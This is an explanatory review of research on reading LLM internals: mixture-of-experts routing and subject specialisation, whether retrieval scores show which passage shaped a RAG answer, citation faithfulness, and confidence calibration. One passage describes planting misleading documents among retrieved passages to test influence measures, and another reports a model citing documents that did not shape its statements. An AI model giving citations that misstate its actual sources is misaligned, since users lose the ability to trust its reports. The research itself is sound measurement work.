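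The neurons for medicine were spread unevenly over experts that also held neurons for other subjects. Experts with an unusually large share of a subject's neurons tended to receive more of its tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts' combined share of routing was 26 percentage points higher for their own subject than for other subjects. In an older Qwen model, the difference was less than 4 points. Part of this link is built into the measurement, because the neuron score includes the router weight. Correcting for how often each expert runs lowered the typical correlation between holding a subject's neurons and receiving its tokens from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. Experts are therefore partly specialized by subject, to a degree that depends on the model.

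### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave three models the questions from MMLU, sorted into nine domains, and averaged each expert's router weight over each domain. They then listed the top experts for each domain. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either, and the result averaged about 0.87. In each layer, a "standing committee" of one to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight.

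The design probably exaggerates the overlap, because the researchers recorded router weights only at the last token of each prompt. In a multiple-choice exam, that token is likely to be the same piece of formatting whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues found that format matters a lot. The top neurons for multiple-choice and ordinary text on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

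The committees also changed with the type of text. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, they again found small committees, but only eight of the 28 committee places they list went to experts that had been on the same layer's committee for the exam. So the evidence supports a group of experts that is stable across exam subjects, but not across all types of text. Switching off a layer's committee sharply reduced the number of correct exam answers, but the researchers did not compare this with switching off other busy experts.

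### What the router can read

Both the preferences and the overlap could have a simpler cause. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router only multiplies a token's internal vector by a matrix $W_r$. For two tokens with vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\lVert W_r x_1 - W_r x_2 \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and mostly go to the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five models. The reverse does not hold. A vector has far more dimensions than there are experts, so very different vectors can get the same scores, and two tokens that go to the same experts need not have much in common.

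On this account, experts are used more for some subjects than others to the extent that texts on different subjects have different internal vectors, and committees arise from whatever the vectors share, such as sentence structure. But the vectors also reflect many other things. The researchers took solutions that various reasoning models had written to 30 competition math problems, and measured which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. Two writers' solutions to the same problem had about 60% of their most-used experts in common, no more than one writer's solutions to two different problems, so the writer affected routing about as much as the problem did.

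Routing can also change between the prompt and the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia article about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. The overlap during reading depended partly on the chat formatting around the prompt, and ERNIE, a non-reasoning model, did not show it to the same degree. Still, someone who records routing only on the prompt can miss differences that appear in the answer.

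Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each vector into the part that can affect the router's scores and the part that cannot. In every layer of six models, information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the second part, most strongly so in the middle layers. They conclude that one layer sorts tokens only coarsely, and that the sequence of experts over several layers is more informative. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced something, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents took the same path through nine layers.

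A path is more specific than a single expert. With 32 experts per layer, there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible nine-layer paths, so it is not very surprising that tokens on the same path are alike. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not reroute a colon to see whether the model would then handle it differently.

### Experiments that keep the word fixed

A token's routing might depend on which word it is rather than on what the word means. To separate the two, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a shared word had either the same sense or different senses. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the word's two uses activated fewer experts in common when the senses differed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and larger in bigger models.

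This is good evidence that meaning affects routing, because the word was the same in both sentences. But the differences were small, and the model was prompted to define the word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than in ordinary use.

Ternovtsii and Bilak report a much larger difference in their small model designed for interpretability. The experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" overlapped by only 14% to 33%, depending on the layer. But this is a single pair of phrases, and without comparing two phrases about river banks, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the sense of the word.

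*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also reports that 44% to 54% of the experts' specialisation in its small models was syntactic rather than semantic. Even if meaning had a large effect on routing, that would not show that any particular expert has a particular meaning.

### One narrow task or many unrelated features

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts have describable jobs, but narrower ones than "medicine" or "law". To label an expert, they collected the 20 passages where its router weight times the size of its output was highest. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description from these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Another, in Qwen3, responds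 to the provinces and districts of Iran. A few labels were broader, such as one for patents and legal documents.

A second language model then used each description to tell ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, which combines precision (the share of passages labeled active that really were) with recall (the share of active passages the model found).

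Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and calculated each expert's direct contribution to a chosen word. In most cases, the labelled expert was the top contributor in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The results do show that the router consistently selected experts on sentences written from their labels. On sentences written for other experts, it left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a randomly chosen expert. Herbst and colleagues did not remove any expert, so their calculation is weaker evidence of influence than an ablation.

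#### How RouterInterp matches features to experts

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert instead handles a collection of unrelated things. Their method, RouterInterp, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. The entries in the list are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as words for injuries. For gpt-oss-20b, the list had 131,072 features, with an average of 64 or 128 active at each token.

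To find the features that lead the router to pick expert $i$, the researchers start from its margin of selection:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i, \qquad c_{if} = z_f \, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the expert's routing logit and $\tau_i$ is the threshold it must exceed for the expert to be selected. For feature $f$, $z_f$ is its activation and $d_f$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations $x$. The result, $c_{if}$, estimates how much of the margin $s_i - \tau_i$ is due to the feature. If an expert's logit is 0.3 above the threshold and an injury feature contributes 0.5, removing the feature would leave the logit 0.2 below the threshold, so the expert wouldn't run.

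The method averages each feature's positive contributions over tokens where the router selected the expert, then subtracts the average over tokens where it did not. This removes the score of features that support the expert equally whether or not the router selects it. Each feature is assigned to at most one expert, and the highest-scoring features assigned to an expert become that expert's features.

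#### Eleven clusters out of twenty features

The researchers then had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its top 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, they would fall into about

$$50\left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

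different clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE. One expert in gpt-oss-20b had features for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code and citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Predicting exactly one cluster is rather strict, because a real medical expert might have separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration. But 11 of 50 clusters are hard to fit into any ordinary subject. The averages are still clearly below 16.6, so the features have more in common than a random selection would.

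#### What the explanation scores mean

RouterInterp's final step turns an expert's top 45 features into a written description. The researchers tested these descriptions on 15 passages where the expert ran and 85 where it did not, which roughly matches how often an expert runs in practice. They also tested descriptions produced by Herbst and colleagues' method.

| How the expert's activity is predicted | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
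|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from the expert's strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token baseline of 0.30 is barely better than always answering "yes", so 0.49 is a substantial improvement, but it is still far from a reliable description. One version of the method with about the same score had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. At those rates, a description would seem to fit about 10 of the 15 passages in which the expert ran, and about 11 in which it did not.

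The scores above 0.8 from Herbst and colleagues contradict this less directly than they seem to. Their test used ten passages of each kind, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67. A description that finds 64% of the true cases and wrongly accepts 13% of the others scores about 0.72 on that balanced test, but about 0.54 on the test with 15 true cases and 85 others. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive examples from the passages in which the expert was most active, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage in which it ran.

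The two accounts may therefore describe different parts of the same expert's work. An expert could make its largest contributions when closing LaTeX brackets and still run on many other tokens, where it adds less. The accounts do conflict over whether a short label covers most of what an expert does. On that question, the test on all kinds of activity is more relevant to someone reading a log.

RouterInterp describes when an expert runs, but not what it then does. Lasy and colleagues suggest that seemingly unrelated inputs may go to the same expert because they need similar processing. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that all the selected experts in a standard layer write to the same coordinates. This makes it hard to isolate one expert's contribution by looking at the layer's output.

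### How load balancing shapes the choice

Some of what the router learns has nothing to do with meaning. Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. Efficient training also requires a balanced load at each step because very large models keep their experts on different devices, as *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains.

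Developers often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version,

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x_t) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $E$ is the number of experts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The penalty is zero when the average routing probability is the same for every expert.

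Suppose all the tokens in a batch come from medical texts. Sending them all to expert 17 would incur a large penalty, while spreading them evenly over the experts would incur none. Write each token's vector as $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is what the tokens share and $\xi_t$ is what distinguishes them. The paper proves that, when the logits are small, a router that nearly minimises this penalty gives almost the same value to every expert for $\mu$. Softmax depends only on the differences between experts' values, so $\mu$ has almost no effect on the choice. If $\mu$ encodes the fact that the text is medical, the penalty trains the router to ignore that fact.

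This penalty is only one part of the training objective, and its effect depends on how developers calculate it. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared balancing the load within small batches with balancing it across the global batch, which contains a wider mix of text. With global balancing, an expert can take many of the medical tokens as long as other experts take more of the rest. Models trained this way developed interpretable specialisation by domain, but training was 5.8% slower. Lasy and colleagues also cite small batches as a reason experts may collect unrelated features. In some models that balance the load without this kind of penalty, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no sign that the router suppressed what the tokens had in common. Whether a model has anything like a medical expert may therefore depend on a training setting its developers chose for speed.

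### What one selected expert tells a reader

The log entry for expert 17 shows that the router scored it high enough to run on that token in that layer. To infer whether the text is medical, a reader also needs to know how often the expert runs on medical text, how often it runs on other text, and how common medical text is.

Suppose that expert 17 runs for 40% of medical tokens and 10% of all others, which would be a strong preference. In a general-purpose chatbot where 3% of tokens are medical, the probability that a token sent to expert 17 is medical is

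$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.03}{0.40 \times 0.03 + 0.10 \times 0.97} \approx 0.11$$

So about nine in ten of the tokens routed to the "medical expert" are not medical. In the hospital's chatbot, where perhaps 90% of all tokens are medical, the same calculation gives 97% for the share of the expert's tokens that are medical, but most of that confidence comes from the 90% base rate rather than the routing log.

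These rates have to come from the same model, and from text in the same format as the text in question. A program trained on routing across many layers may predict the subject much better than one expert's routing does, because it can combine many weak clues. Even a perfect prediction would not show that expert 17 supplies medical knowledge. To show that, someone would have to silence the expert and compare the damage across subjects, and also with the damage from silencing other experts that run equally often.

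## Whether retrieval scores show which passage shaped the answer

Suppose the hospital's chatbot also searches a library of clinical guidelines before it answers. For the drug-dose question, the log lists five passages with scores from 0.91 down to 0.78. A separate model calculated these scores by comparing each passage with the question before the answer existed, and in the usual design the language model never receives them. The score of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that the answer came mainly from the top-scoring passage.

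The retrieval score therefore explains why the passage was in the prompt. It shows that the passage shaped the answer only if a good match is also useful to this particular model, and if the model relied on the passage instead of something it had learned in training. Researchers have tested both steps and found a real but weak connection at each.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Encoders, the models that turn text into vectors for a search engine, score similarity on different scales. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the encoder, between 17.5% and 84.5% of the same pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

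| Encoder | Agreement with people on the order of pairs | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

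The second column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. All six encoders order the pairs about equally well, and e5-base, which gives some of the highest scores, does slightly better than the rest. With e5-base and gte-base, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of only about 0.2. If the hospital uses one of these encoders, even the lowest-scoring passage in the log, at 0.78, looks like a good match but may be barely related to the question.

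Tacheny corrects the scale by fitting a rising curve for each encoder, such as

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine and $a$ and $b$ come from other pairs that people have rated. After this correction, a threshold of 0.8 picked out pairs of similar quality with every encoder: people had rated 79% to 86% of them at least 0.8. But a rising curve never changes the order, so a misleading passage in first place stays in first place. The corrected number also depends on the instructions that the human raters received, and it shifted on two data sets with different instructions. At best, it predicts how similar people would find two texts, which is still not a prediction about the answer.

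The order also varies somewhat between encoders. Any two of the six gave opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons between two pairs, so which passage comes first in a log can depend on which encoder the developers chose.

An earlier mathematical result shows how a similarity value can be arbitrary even when the model behind it works well. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear models of the kind that recommend films or products. These models give each user and item a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from their dot product. For example, if a user has the vector (2, 1) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot products are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the two items is 0. Doubling the user's second coordinate and halving the items' second coordinates gives (2, 2), (1, 0.5)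 and (1, −0.5). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the items is now 0.6.

Under one common training objective, training favours neither of these versions. Under a second objective the scaling is fixed, so the cosines are unique, though not necessarily meaningful. Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks but prove it only for linear models. One remedy they suggest is to train a model directly on cosine similarity. Their result is a reason to check what an encoder's scores mean, but it doesn't show that the scores of modern search engines are meaningless, and the close agreement on order in Tacheny's test suggests that they aren't.

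### From relevance to a better answer

Developers usually judge a search engine by whether it finds relevant passages. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how far relevance translates into better answers. They had Llama-3-8B answer search queries with and without retrieved passages, and defined the benefit of the passages as

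$$U = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

where $P$ is the quality of the answer. If quality rises from 0.64 to 0.70, the benefit is about 0.09. They then compared the benefit with nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that is 1 when the most relevant passages are at the top.

On 97 queries with detailed human relevance judgements, the correlation between the passages' relevance and their benefit to the answer was positive but small, and it shrank as the prompt included more passages. Some queries gained little from highly relevant passages, though there were no cases where irrelevant passages helped a lot. The design should if anything favour a correlation, because the researchers measured answer quality by similarity to documents that people had judged relevant, so a model could score well just by repeating a relevant passage.

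The correlation relies on human judgements of relevance, which a live system doesn't have. In a follow-up, *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) used retrieval scores instead. For 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, they compared the top passage's score with the benefit of putting the top two passages in the prompt. The rank correlation was between 0.13 and 0.16 across three search engines. If both quantities roughly followed a bell curve, the question with the higher top score would also have the larger benefit in about 54 or 55 of every 100 pairs. Combining the score with many other signals, including the readability of the passages and the model's confidence in its answer, raised the correlation to no more than 0.26.

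Better search still produced better answers on average. Average F1 was 0.33 with BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. It rose to 0.40 when a second model reordered the results and to 0.48 with the encoder E5. A developer may therefore have good reason to use a better search engine, even though its scores are a poor guide to how much the passages helped with a particular question.

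One reason for the weak connection is that the model may already be able to answer without the passage. The follow-up gives the example of a question about who won the most valuable player award in American professional basketball most often. One relevant passage mentioned a player's record six awards but didn't name him. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without the passage but got the answer wrong with it, so this relevant passage had a negative benefit.

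These correlations are computed across different questions, but someone reading a log wants to compare passages retrieved for the same question. Scores can differ between questions for reasons unrelated to the passages. For example, BM25 adds up a contribution from each matching word, so longer queries tend to produce higher scores. The correlation within a single question could therefore be stronger.

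### Useful to which model?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did compare passages for the same question. They gave each passage $d$ to a model $\mathcal L$ on its own and calculated

$$u(d; \mathcal{L}, q) = \mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{L}(q, d)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{L}(q, \varnothing)\big)$$

where Acc is 1 if the answer to question $q$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. A passage is useful if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it. The researchers tested the top 20 search results for each question on Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

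Whether a passage was useful depended on the model. On the questions from Google users, Llama got 58% right with all 20 passages and 76% right with only the ones useful to it. With the passages useful to one of the Qwen models, it got 64% to 66% right. Part of Llama's advantage with its own passages is built in, because the researchers selected them by checking that Llama answered correctly. By this definition, a passage also can't be useful to a model that already knows the answer, so the set chosen for a knowledgeable model may leave out passages another model needs. A retrieval score can't measure this kind of usefulness, because the search engine gives a passage the same score whichever model reads it.

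The researchers also used nDCG over the top five places to measure how well several rankings put the useful passages first. If a question has one useful passage, the score is 1 when that passage is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.50 when it is third, and 0 when it is below fifth. If two of the 20 passages are useful, a random order would average about 0.18.

| How the passages were ranked | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
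|---|---|---|
| By the search engine | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| By the model's attention weights while answering | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| By how probable each passage makes a draft answer | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| By the model itself, when asked to rank them with a draft answer at hand | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The search engine's ranking is clearly informative about which passage shaped the answer, more so than attention weights. But it is far from reliable, and the model that uses the passages can improve on it.

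Of the tests so far, this one comes closest to checking the ranking claim. But it tests each passage alone, so it can't detect passages that help only in combination or that repeat one another. It also counts only changes from a wrong answer to a right one. A passage that changes a correct answer to a wrong one has a lot of influence, but this test would count it as useless.

### Evidence that the model may have overridden

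A passage can contain the answer without being its source. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models rely on their own knowledge even when the search has found relevant text. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, into small sub-questions called facets. Three models answered every facet in three ways: using only the retrieved passages, using the passages together with their own knowledge, and using no passages at all. The pattern of successes and failures determined most of the labels.

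| Label | What it means | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | The model fails with passages only, but succeeds when it can use its own knowledge | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The model fails without passages and succeeds with passages only | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | The model succeeds all three ways | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Misaligned | The passages are on the topic but contradict the answer or don't support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
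| Failed | The search finds nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |

Elchafei and colleagues interpret the first row as models ignoring good evidence and conclude that this is a much bigger problem than poor search. The labels can't fully support that conclusion because they are based on which answers succeeded, not on whether changing a passage changed the answer. A model that fails with passages only may have ignored the evidence, or the passages may not have contained the answer.

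Their own worked example fits the second explanation. The question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The best passage had a similarity of 0.82 for one facet and 0.77 for the other. Given only the passages, the model declined to answer either facet, but when it could use its own knowledge, it correctly named Billy Vessels. The researchers labelled both facets "overridden", although they described the evidence for the second as insufficient. Most users would want a model to fall back on what it knows when the passages don't settle the question. But under either explanation, a passage with a score of 0.82 did not supply the answer.

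The percentages are also a poor guide to current systems. The models tested were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B, all now old, and their results differed widely. On the medical facets, the share of overridden evidence was 12.5% for Gemini and 38.2% for Llama.

Passages can also make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4o mini correctly gave the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier as "Serb" without any passages, but wrongly answered "Bosnian" with them. A list of retrieval scores can't distinguish this case from the one about Billy Vessels.

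### Removing, replacing and copying passages

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, started with HotpotQA questions and the five passages that BM25 ranked highest for each. They picked one target passage per question, then removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or duplicated it.

| Share of correct answers | Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
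| Original five passages | 58.5% | 69% |
| Target removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Target replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
| Target copied | 58.5% | 67% |

Removing a single passage halved the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen, and lowered GPT-5.2's by 21 percentage points. Qwen's accuracy was 22% in a separate run with no passages, so the removed passage accounted for most of its gain from retrieval. This is strong evidence that the removed passages influenced the answers, but the researchers had chosen them because they were likely to matter. They preferred passages that the model reported using and that the data set lists as evidence, and took the one with the highest retrieval score only when no other passage qualified. The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of always removing the top-scoring passage.

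BM25 calculates its score from the words in the query and the passage, so an exact copy of a passage has the same score as the original. Adding the copy left Qwen's accuracy unchanged, and the small drop for GPT-5.2 was well within chance. A passage can therefore share the highest score in the log without making the answers more accurate.

The other result comes from comparing three kinds of replacement on about 99 questions: a random non-supporting passage, the non-supporting passage with the highest BM25 score for the question, and the non-supporting passage most similar to the target. Accuracy was 35.4% with all three, so a higher retrieval score did not make up for missing the needed facts. The sample is small, and even the random replacement may have been close to the topic, because all the candidates came from the short list that HotpotQA supplies with each question.

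#### Passages that work together

HotpotQA questions often need two passages. For 51 of these questions, Jain and Vedam removed each passage separately and then both together. Average F1 fell by 0.205 without the first passage, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without both. Adding the two single losses would predict a joint loss of 0.391, about four fifths of the actual one, though Jain and Vedam emphasise that the joint loss is far larger than either single loss.

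The interaction is clearer in individual cases. In seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. Neither passage would have appeared to matter by its leave-one-out score, as happens with duplicates. Retrieval scores also miss this interaction, because in the usual setup the search engine scores each passage independently of the others.

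#### The effect of the order

The score usually also sets the order of the passages in the prompt, and that order can itself affect the answer. In their 2025 experiment, Tian and colleagues reversed the order for 6,980 queries, so that the best match came last. This reduced the average benefit from 0.092 to 0.085 with two passages, and from 0.092 to 0.061, or by about a third, with 15. The 15 passages were the same in both orders, so the loss came entirely from their positions. In a long prompt, a passage may therefore affect the answer more because the search engine placed it first, even if another passage contains the same facts.

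#### Planted documents

Another approach is to plant a document that is known to cause a wrong answer and see whether a measure of influence can find it. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, replaced one of five documents with a text designed to mislead the model, and collected 3,000 wrong answers. They ranked the documents by an Influence Score:

$$IS_i = H(\text{all documents}) - H(\text{document } i \text{ alone})$$

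Here $H$ is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The planted document ranked first in 86% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, and was always in the top three.

The first term of the Influence Score is the same for all five documents, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the model's answers are when it sees each document by itself, which is narrower than influence. A planted text that flatly asserts a single answer should score high, whatever the other documents contribute. Asking the model which document was responsible worked in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and data set. The average over the nine combinations was 82%, only about four points below the Influence Score.

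A second test comes closer to intervening on the full prompt. Gerami and colleagues had the model answer once from the two documents with the highest Influence Scores and once from the other three. GPT-4, acting as judge, usually found the first answer closer to the original. Repeating the test with the two documents that the search engine ranked highest would help show whether the scores justify the extra computation.

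### The missing comparison

To test the ranking claim directly, researchers would compare the retrieval score of each passage in a prompt with its effect on the answer, over many questions. None of the experiments above reports this correlation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a suitable measure of influence, the Shapley values of the retrieved documents for each generated token. But most of the evidence on whether higher-scoring passages have more influence is indirect.

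*TokenShapley* (2025) describes a simpler test of similarity, with 500 lookup tasks in which a model had to find values in a text of about 5,000 tokens. Comparing text embeddings identified the true source in only 57.8% of cases. The paper's Shapley-based method found it every time, as did a sampling method with 64 samples per answer. An ordinary search for the exact text would also have found it every time. Embeddings are meant to capture meaning and may do badly on tasks that depend on exact strings, so the result probably understates how well they work on ordinary prose. Drug names and doses also depend on exact strings, so embeddings may do badly on them too.

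For a single answer, rerunning the model without a passage tests that passage's effect directly, so there is no need to rely on a correlation. With the hospital's five passages, six runs (one with all five, and five with one removed) show the effect of removing each passage, and 32 runs cover every combination. If the answer about the dose stays the same without the passage that scored 0.91, either another passage was enough or the model could produce the answer without any passages. A run with no passages helps to tell which.

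### Citations

Most users see citations, not retrieval scores. A cited document may not have shaped the answer, even though the model that wrote the answer also chose the citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model can state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that supports this. Readers can check the document to confirm that the citation is correct, but this won't tell them whether it is faithful.

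The researchers looked for citations added in this way by taking short phrases from answers by Command R+, which Cohere designed to answer with citations, and appending each phrase to a document the model had not cited for it. They then ran the question again. The phrases were typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and could not support a statement. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 55% if the model had originally cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but had gone uncited.

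Under the conditions most favourable to citation, the model cited 57% of the altered documents. The paper summarises this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also comes from one model, now more than two years old. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, especially when the document is on the right topic.

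A source can also influence an answer without being cited. In one worked example from 2026, an answer's citations passed a check against the data set's list of supporting evidence. Removing the sources one at a time showed that seven uncited sources shifted the output, while one of the cited sources had only a weak effect. A reviewer who read only the cited sources would have missed all seven, though a single example doesn't show how common this is.

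## Whether confidence tracks being right

A confidence figure is a forecast of whether an answer is right, not a pointer to a passage or an expert. The hospital's staff can therefore use questions with known answers to check whether their chatbot's figures match how often it is right (calibration) and whether they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination). This check doesn't show whether the model acts on its confidence, for example by declining to answer when confidence is low.

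### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

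Researchers mostly measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score is the average of $(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both discrimination and calibration, and lower is better.

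| Confidence on the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as reported | 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.245 |
| Corrected to 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.225 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.228 |

Correcting the figures removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC barely above chance. If the staff double-check the 100 answers with the lower confidence, they find 40 of the 70 errors, compared with about 35 if they check 100 at random.

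### What rescaling can fix

Token probabilities are often much too high, and the standard correction is temperature scaling, which recalculates them at a higher softmax temperature $T$. With two options, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

A gap of 8 gives a confidence of 0.9997. Dividing the gap by $T = 4.1$ reduces it to 1.95, and the confidence falls to 0.88. To choose $T$, testers need questions with known answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) chose the value that minimised ECE on two-choice questions, which was 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) fitted 3.4 for a Phi model, which lowered its ECE to 0.047. But rescaling did not raise the Phi model's AUROC, which was only 0.60 beforehand.

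Rescaling can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it keeps the answers in the same order. At $T = 4.1$, a gap of 6 gives a confidence of 0.81, but a wrong answer with a gap of 8 still ranks above a right answer with a gap of 6. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this on yes-or-no questions about whether one variable directly causes another. Raising the temperature reduced the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, substantially on one of the data sets, but hardly changed its AUROC.

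With three or more options, changing the temperature can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 give the leading option a probability of 0.91, and logits of 3, 1 and −9 give it 0.88. At a temperature of 4, these become 0.51 and 0.60. The ranking can change more when a system calculates its confidence by pooling answers that mean the same thing. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that tuning a single temperature improved both the discrimination and the calibration of such pooled figures. The temperature changes the token probabilities before the answers are pooled, so it can reorder the final figures as well as rescale them.

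### When the model reasons before it answers

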